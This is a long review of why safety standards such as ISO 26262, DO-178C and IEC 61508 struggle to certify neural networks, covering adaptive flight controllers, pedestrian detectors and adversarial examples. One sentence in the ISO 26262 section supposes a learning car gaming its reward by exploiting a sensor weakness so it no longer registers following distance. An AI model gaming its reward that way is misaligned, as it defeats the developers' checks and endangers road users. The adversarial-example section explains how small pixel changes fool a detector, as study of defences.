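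The last criterion is that the network produces no hazardous outputs, whatever the quality of its inputs. Developers could set fixed bounds on the output or add a monitor that checks for large departures from the expected output. This criterion is close to Rushby's minimum competency and is the easiest to support with conventional evidence.

Correct mapping is the hardest because someone must describe the intended function well enough to compare the network with it, and much of the appeal of networks is that they can learn functions nobody has described. Kurd and Kelly expected that developers would have to restrict networks to make a safety argument possible, for example by switching off learning once the product was in use, but that too many restrictions would remove the reason for using a network.

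### A constrained network for a jet engine

Kurd and Kelly (2007) attempted a compromise in *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems*, which describes a "safety critical artificial neural network", or SCANN. The network is built from fuzzy rules, which use graded terms. For example, a blade temperature might count as "high" to a degree of 0.7, and a rule about high temperatures then applies with that strength. Engineers can read what the network has learned because it is stored as rules. Training adjusts the rules, but only within constraints that engineers have derived from a hazard analysis.

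In *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control*, Kurd and Kelly (2005) applied the design to a simulated jet engine. One of the main hazards in such an engine is surge, a violent pulsation of the airflow that can cut the thrust or destroy the engine. Engineers therefore keep the engine at a set distance from the conditions in which surge begins. A learning controller within such limits could adapt as the engine wears, and Kurd and Kelly reported benefits in cost and safety.

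The fixed limits were also a weakness. *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in 'Intelligent' Aero-Engine Control*, by Kurd, Kelly and colleagues, gives the example of a pilot who needs maximum thrust to avoid a collision. In normal flight, the engine should keep a surge margin of 6.6% and a turbine blade temperature of 813 °C. In the emergency, a margin of 1% and a temperature of 1,730 °C would be acceptable, since a damaged engine is better than a crash. A controller with fixed limits cannot make that trade-off and could even increase the danger. Kurd and colleagues also found it impractical to work out the limits by hand for controllers with several inputs, and an engine has several controllers that affect one another.

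Kurd and colleagues proposed that the system should assess its risks in flight and set new limits for itself. An assessor would then have to trust the model that predicts those risks, and a fixed limit is much easier to check. They acknowledge that a faulty prediction could introduce new dangers. The proposal was a framework with an outline of a safety argument, far from a commercial product.

### Flight controllers that learn

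Aerospace engineers had more resources and a more urgent reason to want learning controllers. A flight controller measures how far the aircraft is from the desired state and multiplies this error by factors called gains to decide how far to move the rudder or elevators. The right gains depend on speed and altitude, so engineers usually use a method called gain scheduling. They work out and test a set of gains for each of many flight conditions, and the computer selects the stored set that fits the current condition.

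Engineers cannot prepare a set of controller gains for every way an aircraft might lose part of a wing, so NASA and others worked on controllers that find new gains during flight, some of them using neural networks. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, reviews the results from NASA's Ames Research Center. After five decades of research on adaptive control, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not certified any learning flight controller for civil airspace. Jacklin attributes this to the lack of a settled way to verify one. A software fault in a controller that can save a damaged aircraft can also make an undamaged one impossible to fly.

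Most of the work of certifying an adaptive controller would have been the same as for any other flight software. Jacklin sorted the demands of DO-178B, the aviation software standard of the time, under 25 headings and found only six harder to meet for an adaptive controller. The six concerned requirements, performance, verification plans, test cases, the overall certification plan and the records of development.

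Requirements are a problem because the usual measures of stability assume constant gains. Gain margin, for example, is roughly the factor by which engineers could raise a gain before the aircraft oscillated out of control. If a controller keeps changing its own gains, a gain margin is valid only for the moment at which it is calculated.

Verification is harder still, because testers must show that the controller learns the right thing, and quickly enough. Jacklin considers a single unit of a neural network with six weighted inputs. Determining the weights requires at least six independent measurements, but real sensors are often not independent. Two accelerometers on the same wing, for example, may give nearly the same reading. In that case, many sets of weights fit the data equally well, or none does, and a tester has no correct answer to compare the learned weights with.

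Good control can also make learning worse. The controller learns from its errors, so when the aircraft flies well, little is left to learn from except sensor noise. The algorithm may then fit its weights to the noise and drift away from a solution that was working. Engineers can switch learning off while the errors are small, or add small disturbances to keep it on track, though these make the flight less steady. Faster learning doesn't solve the problem either, because it often causes rapid oscillations.

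Mathematicians can prove some controllers stable with a method named after Lyapunov. They describe an aircraft's deviation from its desired state with a list of numbers, x, which changes at a rate of Ax, where the matrix A describes how the aircraft responds. They then look for a function V(x) = xᵀPx that is positive for every nonzero deviation and decreases over time, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. V decreases if AᵀP + PA = −Q for some positive-definite matrix Q, because V then changes at a rate of −xᵀQx, which is negative unless x is zero. If such a P exists, the deviation eventually dies away.

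Jacklin accepts the mathematics of the proof but sees three obstacles to using it for certification. It depends on A, which changes when the aircraft is damaged. It shows that the aircraft will recover, but not whether it will recover before hitting the ground. Few engineers can follow such proofs, so an FAA official may not give them much credit.

Simulation was the main alternative. In its simplest form, engineers try every combination of a few values for each parameter. Three parameters with five values each require 5³, or 125, runs (Jacklin mistakenly gives 243, which is 3⁵), and ten parameters require almost ten million. NASA's Langley centre developed a program called RASCLE that finds dangerous combinations with fewer runs by searching in whichever direction stability falls fastest. Another NASA tool calculates during the flight how reliable the network's output is, and Jacklin and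 colleagues tested it on an F-15 research aircraft.

Critical flight software often includes two differently written programs that do the same job, so that a disagreement between them reveals a fault. This check is harder to use with learning controllers, because two of them may reach the same end state by different routes and can therefore disagree along the way even when both are working properly.

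Some developers thought that Jacklin had exaggerated the difficulties, and that adaptive software could satisfy every point of DO-178B by ordinary methods. Jacklin agrees that developers can write all the required documents. But the standard contains no measure of whether a plan for testing a learning algorithm is adequate, so the FAA and the engineers who deal with it would have to decide without an earlier approval to guide them. Green and Keyes had described a similar circular problem for expert systems twenty years before.

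### Why no field formed

According to Kurd and Kelly, neural networks stayed in advisory roles because convincing safety arguments were lacking. Those roles in turn gave few people a reason to work on assurance. If a network only makes suggestions, the developer can rely on the user to catch its mistakes and has less need of a safety case.

Having a human in charge also made approval easier. Jacklin mentions a light-aircraft autopilot with a button that levels the wings, even from a 75-degree bank. Its makers got it certified as a tool for the pilot. Jacklin suggests that an adaptive controller that the pilot has to switch on might also qualify under a less strict category.

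How much safety the human adds is less certain. Rushby repeats the folklore that people either ignore a decision aid or follow it completely, in which case it is in effect autonomous. Rushby's account of R1, an expert system that worked out the components of VAX computers, suggests that human review can also hide a program's weaknesses. R1 passed its acceptance test on 50 orders, many of them trivial. A year later, R1 was officially in routine use, but a human expert was still checking its plans and changing 40% to 50% of them, which protected the customers.

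The networks of the time were small enough that researchers hoped to interpret or constrain them. An engine controller has a handful of inputs, each with a physical meaning, and an engineer can discuss what should happen when one is too high. Even so, Kurd and colleagues found it impractical to derive limits by hand once a controller had several inputs. A network that takes a modest camera image of 640 by 480 pixels has 307,200 inputs, one for each pixel, and no single pixel means anything on its own.

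The shortage of products awaiting approval probably mattered most. NASA had money, test aircraft and specialised tools, and the US Air Force had its own programme for verifying adaptive controllers. But Jacklin notes that research projects restrict their test conditions to get results quickly and leave others to develop a certifiable product. Few companies had much reason to do so. Gain scheduling was good enough for ordinary flights, and carmakers could keep using their tables, so a company that rejected a learned component lost some performance but could still sell its aircraft or cars.

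## What certification standards assume, and where learned components do not fit

Carmakers could fall back on their tables for engine control, but they have no written rule for an emergency brake that must react only to people. In the mid-2010s, engineers trying to show that such a brake was safe would have used ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles. Its counterparts were DO-178C for aircraft software and IEC 61508, the general industrial standard from which ISO 26262 derives. All three date from 2010 or 2011.

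According to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018), ISO 26262 rests on the principle that sufficiently rigorous development reduces the risk from software failures to an acceptable level. Developers apply methods from a set of tables, and they apply more of them at higher automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs). For example, the standard recommends "graceful degradation", in which a system keeps working with reduced functions after a fault, at ASIL A and B, and highly recommends it at C and D. It highly recommends an independent backup running in parallel only at D, the highest level.

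### Two brakes on the way down the V

The written-rule brake and SMIRK, the brake with a trained pedestrian detector, have the same two main hazards: missing a pedestrian and braking for no reason. ISO 26262 assumes that engineers completely specify the software's behaviour at every level on the left side of the V-model. They can do this for the written rule because every finer requirement follows from the four-second threshold.

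Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, point out that "identify pedestrians" is a good high-level requirement for the detector and that engineers can trace it to a hazard. Engineers can also specify the training data in detail, such as the range of distances and clothing it must include. But they have no statement of which patterns of pixels make up a pedestrian. The training images are a poor substitute for one, because each image is an example of only one input, while a specification can cover infinitely many in a sentence. Training doesn't verify the network either, because the algorithm adjusts the weights to fit those same images.

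Salay and colleagues suggest partial specifications, such as that no pedestrian is more than nine feet tall. Developers can then reject any taller detection or build the limit into the training. This would prevent some ghost braking, but it would not help the car find a pedestrian whom the detector has missed.

At the design stage, ISO 26262 requires small components with one clear job each, so that an assessor can understand them separately. SMIRK partly complies, since its radar logic, detector and safety cage are separate parts. The detector itself is not divided this way, because training determines what each unit in its layers does. Retraining on slightly different images can change all of these roles even if the detector's outputs hardly change. Engineers who lower the threshold in a hand-written braking rule from 4 seconds to 3.5 know which tests to repeat, but after retraining a detector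 they can't assume that anything they learned about its inner workings still holds.

The problem is worse when one network performs the whole task. Salay and colleagues cite an experiment in which Bojarski and others trained a network to steer a car directly from raw sensor data, without separate components for finding the lane or planning a path. Because such "end-to-end" designs would leave an assessor no components to examine, Salay and colleagues recommend that ISO 26262 not encourage them.

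The detector's program code would probably pass, because it is short and conventional and mostly multiplies and adds. Many coding rules don't apply to the weights. For example, one rule forbids using a variable name for two purposes, but weights have no variable names. DO-178C also requires files of parameter values to be correct and complete. Developers could submit the weights as such a file, but no requirement would specify what any single weight should be.

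Reviewers then read the design and the code. They could object to the four-second rule, for instance, because the car starts braking at 78 metres, although braking hard from 70 km/h, at 7 metres per second squared, would stop it within about 27 metres. Reviewers cannot check a list of weights this way. Salay and Czarnecki consider this a real loss even where no specification exists, because everyone knows what people look like, and any reviewer could spot bad logic in a pedestrian detector if the logic were readable.

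Traceability fails for a similar reason. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) explain in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, an Airbus-led survey, that aviation engineers must justify each line of code by a requirement. If somebody had added a line to the hand-written braking code that made it stop for road signs, a reviewer would find no requirement for that line and delete it. A detector might have learned to react to the stripes of a pedestrian crossing as well as to people, and no line of its code would reveal this. Engineers can trace the whole network to the whole requirement, but this doesn't show that the network does nothing else.

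### Full coverage of a network

Structural coverage is supposed to catch what traceability misses. *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a study for the FAA by Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016), lists its purposes under DO-178C, including exposing unintended functions and unreachable code, and showing that the requirements are detailed enough to have a decision structure similar to that of the code. The written brake meets that last condition because its one decision corresponds to one requirement. Tests at 3.9 and 4.1 seconds exercise both outcomes of the decision.

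The code that runs a neural network contains hardly any decisions. In a common design, each unit outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. One short routine does this for every unit, using weights stored in a separate file. Processing a single photograph runs a huge number of sums through the routine, some positive and some negative, so it exercises both outcomes. Only the final comparison, which turns a score into "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", needs a second photograph to exercise both outcomes.

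A small made-up network shows how little this proves. It takes the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, each from 0 to 1, and should report an edge if they differ by more than 0.5. Unit 1 computes left minus right, and unit 2 computes right minus left. Each unit outputs its result if positive and zero otherwise. The network adds the two outputs, subtracts 0.5 and reports an edge if the score is positive. Suppose training wrongly gave the right-hand pixel a weight of 0 instead of 1 in unit 2.

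| Left, right | Score with correct weights | Score with the faulty weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.3 (edge) | 0.3 (edge) |
| 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5 (no edge) | −0.5 (no edge) |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.3 (edge) | −0.5 (no edge) |

The first two tests run every statement and exercise both outcomes of both decisions. Since each decision has only one condition, these tests also satisfy the strictest criterion in common use. Both networks pass with 100% coverage, yet the faulty one misses every edge whose darker side is on the left. Coverage would also stay the same if developers replaced a pedestrian detector's weights with those of a cat detector of the same design.

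A tester who treated each unit as a separate branch would have caught this fault, because unit 2 never passes on a positive value in the first two tests. But in a large network, the behaviour depends on combinations of units. A hundred units that can each be on or off have 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations (more than 10³⁰), though some may never occur. Testers could easily switch every unit on and off once and still miss most of the combinations that do occur.

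### Tests and error rates

Testing, on the right side of the V, carries over best to learned components, because many test methods treat the software as a black box anyway. Salay and colleagues count boundary value analysis and "error guessing", in which experienced testers try inputs they expect to cause trouble, among the techniques that need no change. For boundary value analysis, that seems optimistic when the input is a camera image. A tester can try values on either side of the written brake's four-second boundary, but nobody can say where the boundary between pedestrians and everything else lies in the space of possible images.

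A failed test also means something different for a learned component. If the written brake fails to react at 3.9 seconds, it has a bug that a programmer can fix. A detector that misses one pedestrian in a thousand test images may be working as well as anyone expected. Its developers can add similar images and retrain it, but some errors will remain.

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) compares such rates with the targets in IEC 61508. A safety function at SIL 4, the highest level, may fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Learned classifiers typically get between one in ten and one in a thousand cases wrong, so even those that err only once in a thousand cases fail ten times as often as SIL 4 allows. SMIRK's detector, which may miss up to 7% of nearby pedestrians, is within that range.

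The comparison is somewhat unfair to the network. Adler and Klaes explain that the standards apply these targets only to random hardware faults, so developers who write braking software by hand never have to show how often it fails. Developers of a network routinely measure its error rate, which then looks very poor against a target that conventional software never had to meet.

An automatic braking system also receives more than one image of a pedestrian. If a detector missed 7% of pedestrians in each image, and the misses were independent, it would miss the same person in five consecutive images less than twice in a million times (0.07⁵). But the five images show the same person in the same coat and the same light, so a detector that misses the person in the first image is much more likely to miss them in the others. Developers therefore have to measure how errors cluster and cannot simply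 multiply the miss rates for each image.

### How much of ISO 26262 carries over

Salay and colleagues identified five areas in which machine learning affects ISO 26262: the definition of a hazard, the types of fault, the use of training data, end-to-end designs and the list of prescribed techniques. They did not find a conflict in every case. A network can have unusual faults, such as a bad training set, but these all lead to an ordinary failure, a wrong output for some input. A car that learns by trial and error might avoid a penalty for driving too close to others by exploiting a weakness in its sensors, so that it no longer registers the distance. They argue that existing hazard analysis can deal with this too, because it comes from a fault in how the developers defined the reward. The definition of a hazard is still too narrow, because it covers only harm from malfunctions, and a driver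 who trusts a working system too much can also cause an accident.

They went through the 75 software techniques that Part 6 of the standard prescribes. They assumed that developers would use machine learning only inside single units and connect these with ordinary code, which left 34 techniques to assess. Some apply unchanged, such as deliberately injecting faults, since testers can break a network's connections or alter its weights at random. Others need adapting, such as walkthroughs, in which a programmer explains the code to colleagues step by step. About 40%, or 13 to 14 of the 34, do not apply at all.

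Many of the highly recommended techniques carry over, but mostly at the lower integrity levels, where they matter less. However, part of the 40% has little to do with learning. Salay and colleagues note that the techniques favour languages such as C and Java, and would also be a problem for other mature programming styles. They propose that the standard state the intent of a technique and leave the details open. For example, developers could use any accepted method of making an implementation clearer instead of following a rule about variable names.

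A year later, Salay and Czarnecki assessed every requirement in Part 6. They counted 83 methods, and the difference of eight probably comes from the eight coding guidelines. This time they asked how many of the verification and testing methods can still be used if developers lack a specification, and how many if nobody can interpret the software. They gave each highly recommended method a weight of 2 and each recommended one a weight of 1, then divided the total weight of the methods that were still usable by the total weight of all the methods. For example, if there were two highly recommended methods and one recommended method, and one of the highly recommended methods became unusable, the score would be 3/5, or 0.6. The table gives averages over the four ASILs.

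| Situation | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but readable software | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification, but unreadable software | 0.26 | 0.97 |

A pedestrian detector has neither a full specification nor readable logic. Salay and Czarnecki do not score that combination, but its score cannot exceed the lower figure in each column, so at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods would still apply. The scores depend on one team's judgement of what "applies", and they measure only whether developers can still carry out a method. A method can remain usable while losing most of its value, as full coverage does.

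Salay and Czarnecki then wrote new requirements for supervised learning to fill the gaps; they did not cover other kinds of learning. They kept the phases of Part 6 and added a decision gate for using machine learning, along with partial specifications and requirements for collecting data, choosing a model and training it. They also included patterns for tolerating faults, because a learned component will sometimes be wrong. Salay and colleagues had earlier given the example of two pedestrian detectors with different models and training sets, whose disagreement would signal a possible error to the system.

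### Learning in flight and frozen networks

Aviation's standards make the same assumption as ISO 26262. In *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015) write that current practice assumes engineers completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before anyone operates it. They surveyed adaptive and intelligent algorithms for NASA and listed the certification gaps for each type.

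A controller that keeps learning in flight violates this assumption directly, because its behaviour after take-off depends on what it has learned since. If developers train a network on the ground and then freeze it, they can at least test the version that will fly. Many discussions of the time called both kinds of system "adaptive". Wilkinson and colleagues define the term broadly enough to include networks that adapt only during design, but they distinguish the two cases.

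Wilkinson and colleagues use a fuel gauge as their example of a frozen network. Because fuel tanks have awkward shapes, no simple formula converts the sensor readings into an amount of fuel. Engineers usually run a detailed computer model of the tank and store its results in a large table. The companies Goodrich and Barron Associates used the same model to train a network, which needed far less computing capacity. They checked its accuracy on separate data and developed mathematical methods to guarantee that its output could not bend too sharply between tested points. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that, once frozen, such a network raises much the same concerns as a conventional gauge, as long as somebody has thoroughly reviewed its nonlinear behaviour.

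For the main analysis, engineers at Honeywell chose a harder case, a flight controller that keeps estimating new settings on board and switches to them when triggered by an event such as a pilot's command or a failure. They excluded controllers with stored sets of gains because engineers can verify those with the standard methods of DO-178C, and excluded pretrained, fixed networks for similar reasons.

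The Honeywell engineers then went through the objectives of DO-178C. Several seemed no harder to meet than usual, such as following coding standards, keeping programs from interfering with one another and explaining discrepancies in test results. The difficulties were in breaking down requirements, tracing them and testing. The controller's settings can take infinitely many values and, again, testers often lack a known correct output to compare against. They judged structural coverage "insufficient" for measuring how completely testers had checked such a system.

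Ordinary software testers also rely on equivalence classes, which are groups of inputs that a program treats alike. The written brake program treats all times below four seconds alike, so a test at 3.9 seconds can stand in for a test at 3.8. But nobody knew how to divide everything a controller might learn into a manageable number of such classes, or how to measure what share of it the tests had covered.

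Wilkinson and colleagues therefore wanted to move much of the work from testing to mathematical analysis, and from the software to the whole system. Engineers would first prove that the controller stays stable as long as its settings remain within certain ranges, then add monitors that switch to a fallback if they leave those ranges. The team thought this was possible under existing regulations, but warned that some of the necessary tools did not exist. The team also ran out of resources before completing its table of objectives.

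Setting fixed networks aside looks reasonable for a fuel gauge, because the model of the tank can calculate the right answer for any set of readings, but developers have no such model for pedestrians or runways. The example also reflects the age of the work. The FAA published the report in April 2016, but the Honeywell authors had already written on the subject for NASA in *Final report, regulatory considerations for adaptive systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and Bharadwaj, 2013).

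Vidot and colleagues later examined frozen networks separately, including networks for camera images. Freezing the weights stops the network from changing, but in their view engineers still cannot fully specify the function, trace the weights to requirements or rule out unintended behaviour. Their example is runway detection. No text can describe every way a runway may look in all weather, light and sensor conditions, so developers use millions of images and then have to show that the images represent the conditions in which the aircraft will fly.

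### The entries on artificial intelligence

IEC 61508 mentions artificial intelligence, but accounts of its guidance differ. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, by the chipmaker Analog Devices, summarises the rule as a recommendation against AI at any level above SIL 1, with no recommendation either way at SIL 1. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, published by KAN, a German commission on workplace safety standards, finds "no usable information" on the subject in the standard.

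*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) quotes the standard's passages on AI. A table of software techniques in Part 3 lists "Artificial intelligence / fault correction" as item 5 and rates it "NR", or not recommended, for SIL 2 to SIL 4. The next item, dynamic reconfiguration, has the same rating. According to Part 7, AI can support fault forecasting, fault correction, maintenance and supervision, since "the rules might be derived directly from the specifications".

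The entry therefore concerns software that tries to repair a system's faults while it runs. It mentions rules, which suggests it was written for knowledge-based systems, since a trained network has no rules to derive from a specification. Analog Devices gives the right levels but leaves out this limit on the entry's scope. "Not recommended" is also weaker than a ban, because developers may still use such a technique if they justify it and the assessor agrees.

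Braband works for the rail supplier Siemens Mobility and Schäbe for the inspection company TÜV Rheinland. They argue that the objection in the standard applies to unpredictable reactions to faults, not to a learned component that performs the control function itself. Such a component, in their view, only has to be statistically predictable. Engineers would treat its errors like random hardware failures and reserve part of the permitted failure rate for them.

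Braband and Schäbe give the example of a program that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measured number. If the left group averages 0 and the right group 10, both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the program draws the line at 5, then the chance of a wrong answer is about 3 in 10 million. An engineer can enter that figure in the budget. Braband and Schäbe call the example academic because it assumes that the engineer knows the true distributions, which nobody knows for photographs of pedestrians.

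Even if the entry on AI in IEC 61508 doesn't apply to a learned component, the rest of the standard does, and developers would still have to work through tables of measures intended for readable code. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, observes that ordinary verification mostly works for older, rule-based AI, but that the standard's techniques cannot handle a black box.

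The rail software standard in the mid-2010s was EN 50128, from 2011. Its successor, EN 50716, appeared in November 2023, and NEK's *Railway Applications* (2023) is the Norwegian edition. EN 50716 has a table entry with a much wider title, "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning", so rail engineers can hardly argue that it concerns only fault correction. For "basic integrity", the lowest grade, the table has a dash, meaning no recommendation for or against. The standard's working group plans an amendment, also titled *Railway Applications*, that would give examples of AI in areas not critical to safety and state that the table does not strictly apply to support tools.

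### Other ways to comply

None of these standards is law. The FAA recognises DO-178B and its successor through advisory circulars, which describe one acceptable way to satisfy a regulation but, as Wilkinson and colleagues stress, not the only way. The underlying European rules are much more general. Vidot and colleagues summarise them as requiring a system to safely perform its intended function under all foreseeable conditions, and expect no change to them for frozen networks. However, developers lack an accepted method of showing that they comply.

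The obvious candidate is a safety case that argues directly that the system is safe, whatever methods its developers used. Rushby (2009) recommended this years earlier in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*. Standards work well in conservative fields, because committees can write down what experience has taught them, but in a field that changes quickly that experience comes too late. Adler and Klaes make the same proposal for machines that contain learned components. They add that, if nothing changes, manufacturers might be unable to sell a machine in Europe even if it would make work safer.

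A safety case still needs evidence, and an alternative method should presumably give as much confidence as the one it replaces. Adler and Klaes explain that nobody can check this because the standards don't specify how effective their software measures are, so a developer has no figure to match. Long experience in service could also count as evidence, but Braband and Schäbe put the requirement for SIL 4 at 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years.

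Some developers can avoid the question by building a guard. In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, Rushby describes an arrangement devised by Lui Sha, in which an untrusted controller flies the aircraft within limits set by a certified controller, which takes over when a limit is reached. Engineers more or less know how to certify such a pair for an undamaged aircraft. A damaged aircraft may have to leave the normal limits, and Rushby considers an automatic switch to flying outside them impossible to certify.

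SMIRK's radar is a partial safeguard, since the detector alone cannot stop the car on an empty road. But the radar cannot help with the more serious hazard, which is the detector failing to recognise a pedestrian. If the detector mistakes a pedestrian for a traffic cone, the radar still reports an object ahead, but it would do the same for a real cone. The car would need another way of recognising people to override the detector.

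An authority also has to judge the developers' argument. EPSF's *Artificial intelligence* (2023) sets out the French rail safety body's first thoughts on approving learned components in safety-critical functions. In the foreword, EPSF says it has no expertise in machine learning and hopes to start a discussion with people who do.

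## Deep learning in perception: missing specifications and unexpected errors

The mismatch between learned components and the standards mattered little while engineers could leave such components out of dangerous jobs. Leaving them out became harder once neural networks could recognise objects in photographs better than any hand-written program. Silva Neto and colleagues attribute the change to cheaper sensors and computing power, helped by parallel computing and later cloud computing.

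The best-known result came in 2012, when AlexNet, a network by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, won the ImageNet contest, in which programs name the objects in photographs. AlexNet's five best guesses did not include the correct label for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

This explanation fits the AI that researchers were trying to assure at the time. Of the 144 assurance papers that Silva Neto and colleagues graded highly, 78 were specifically about neural networks or deep learning. Only two explicitly used decision trees, which people can read as a series of questions, to develop safety-critical AI.

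Cheaper computing and the results of 2012 explain the timing less well. Hardware costs fell gradually over two decades, and the growth in papers from 2008 to 2014 had little to do with assurance. For three years after AlexNet, researchers still published at most four assurance papers a year. Some delay is natural, because safety engineers have little to assess until somebody plans a product. Both developments were probably necessary for the turn towards assurance, but they don't explain why it came in 2016 rather than 2013.

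### What counts as a pedestrian

To write a rule for "pedestrian", a programmer would need a set of features that every pedestrian has and nothing else has. "Upright and on two legs" excludes wheelchair users and people who have fallen over, but includes shop-window dummies. Each exception the programmer adds will have exceptions of its own.

Salay and colleagues take up an argument by Spanfelner and others that this kind of perception may be "inherently unspecifiable". A car has to deal with the categories that people use, and there is evidence that rules can define these only partly and that examples are needed too. If so, a team could not avoid machine learning by working harder on the requirements. Salay and colleagues therefore suggest that a standard could require conventional programming for any function that engineers can fully specify, and relax the demand for a complete specification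 for the rest.

The training data then take the place of the requirement. Schweiger, Annighoefer and colleagues, in *Classification for Avionics Capabilities Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, list this among the basic conflicts between learned components and aviation practice, and add that the requirements cannot be seen in the data. Whoever labels the photographs decides, for example, whether a cyclist pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian. If the photographs include no wheelchair users, the developers have in effect left them out of the requirement. A reviewer could notice that gap in a page of text, but to find it in a million photographs, the reviewer would have to think of wheelchair users and search for them.

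In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a talk from the aerospace supplier Collins, Cofer (2023) suggests describing the data by scenes instead of pixels. Engineers would write a script of scenes, and a program would render labelled training images from it. The engineers could then measure which scenes the data cover. This would make gaps easier to see, but someone would still have to include objects such as wheelchairs in the script.

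### Errors from invisible changes

The year after AlexNet's success, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that the network made mistakes no person would make. They took photographs that AlexNet classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong label of their choice. They succeeded with every image they tried, and the changes were hard or impossible to see. In one randomly chosen set, AlexNet labelled every altered photograph "ostrich". The researchers called such images adversarial examples.

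They also tested two small networks that misread fewer than 2% of new handwritten digits. Changes averaging about 0.06, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, were enough to make the networks misread every digit they had been trained on. Random noise of 0.1, though larger, caused practically no errors.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains the difference with simple arithmetic. An invented detector multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, adds the results and reports a pedestrian if the total is above zero. The image has 307,200 pixels, and brightness changes in steps of 1/255. The weights have an average size of 0.001, and some are negative. A photograph of a pedestrian scores 1.0.

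An attacker darkens each pixel by one step if its weight is positive and brightens it by one step if its weight is negative. Each change lowers the score by only about 0.000004, but together they lower it by 307,200 × 0.001 × 1/255, or about 1.2. The score falls to −0.2 and the detector no longer reports a pedestrian, though nobody could see the difference in the image.

If the attacker chose the directions at random, the changes would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.002. Testers who add random noise are therefore very unlikely to find the harmful combination. A controller with only ten inputs would allow a shift of just 0.004, even if its weights were a hundred times larger.

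To attack a real network, the attacker calculates for each pixel whether brightening it would increase the error, then brightens or darkens it by one small step, whichever increases the error. Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to make one network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, though people could still read them easily.

Researchers dispute whether this arithmetic is the main cause in real networks. It assumes that a network behaves almost like a weighted sum close to any given image, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the networks it tested were less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) reports that researchers have not agreed on an explanation.

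Szegedy and colleagues found that an image altered to fool one network often fooled others, even networks trained on different data. The rate varied widely. Between their two small digit-recognition networks, it was 7% in one direction and 20% in the other. This somewhat weakens the proposal to run two different pedestrian detectors and watch for disagreement, because both may fail on some of the same images.

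In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard photograph in which one green pixel makes a network classify a red traffic light as green. They concede that the example is arguably artificial, and a carmaker could object that nobody adjusts individual pixels on a road. But they also report that some modern cars have misread traffic signs, including one on which somebody had altered the digit 3. Adversarial examples are a problem for safety engineers even without an attacker, because they show that a test result for one input may not hold even for nearly identical inputs.

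The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers add altered images to the training data. In the experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, it reduced the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Progress since then has been slow. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected 186 networks that developers had hardened in this way between 2018 and 2024. The most robust one for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, classified 93.6% of normal pictures correctly, but only 75.28% when an attacker could change each pixel by up to eight steps. The best ordinary network scored 99.5% on normal pictures. On the larger ImageNet photographs, the hardened networks scored between about 26% and 64% when the attacker was limited to four steps. On normal photographs, they scored on average 8.5 percentage points lower than ordinary networks of the same design.

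More computing power alone is unlikely to make image classifiers as accurate as people on pictures altered to fool them. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates that matching people on such pictures from the CIFAR-10 dataset with existing methods would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips. People scored only about 90% on the altered pictures, because the rest had been changed so much that their original labels no longer fitted.

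Robust networks don't necessarily share our categories either. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) paired up four leading robust classifiers and generated 1,008 images on which the two in a pair disagreed, such as "lion" against "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each network matched their choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, but the average had to be 50% because exactly one network in each pair agrees with any given choice. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

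### Unfamiliar inputs and confident mistakes

A detector can fail even on images that nobody has tampered with. One cause is distribution shift, where the images in use differ from those in training, for example because the developers collected most of the training images in summer. Salay and colleagues point out that a training set is always incomplete and is not guaranteed to be representative. Even a representative set may contain few of the most dangerous situations, because these are rare.

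A program's error rate can change abruptly even when the program stays the same. In Braband and Schäbe's sorting program, which almost never errs, the two groups average 0 and 10 and the dividing line is at 5. Suppose the higher group are pedestrians and the measurement depends on the light. If their average falls from 10 to 6 at dusk, the line is only one standard deviation below it instead of five, and the program misses about 16% of them. The existing test results would not reveal this, and further tests in daylight would only give a more precise estimate of the daylight error rate.

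This would be less dangerous if the network gave a warning. Most classifiers report a confidence, usually by converting their scores into percentages that add up to 100. But in the sorting example, confidence rises with distance from the dividing line. A measurement of 40 is unlike anything in either group, yet the program would put it in the higher group more confidently than it would a typical member. Reznik and colleagues explain that such classifiers learn to tell the given classes apart but do not necessarily learn to recognise when something belongs to none of them. They cite an experiment by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune in which a network confidently named objects in images that people could not recognise.

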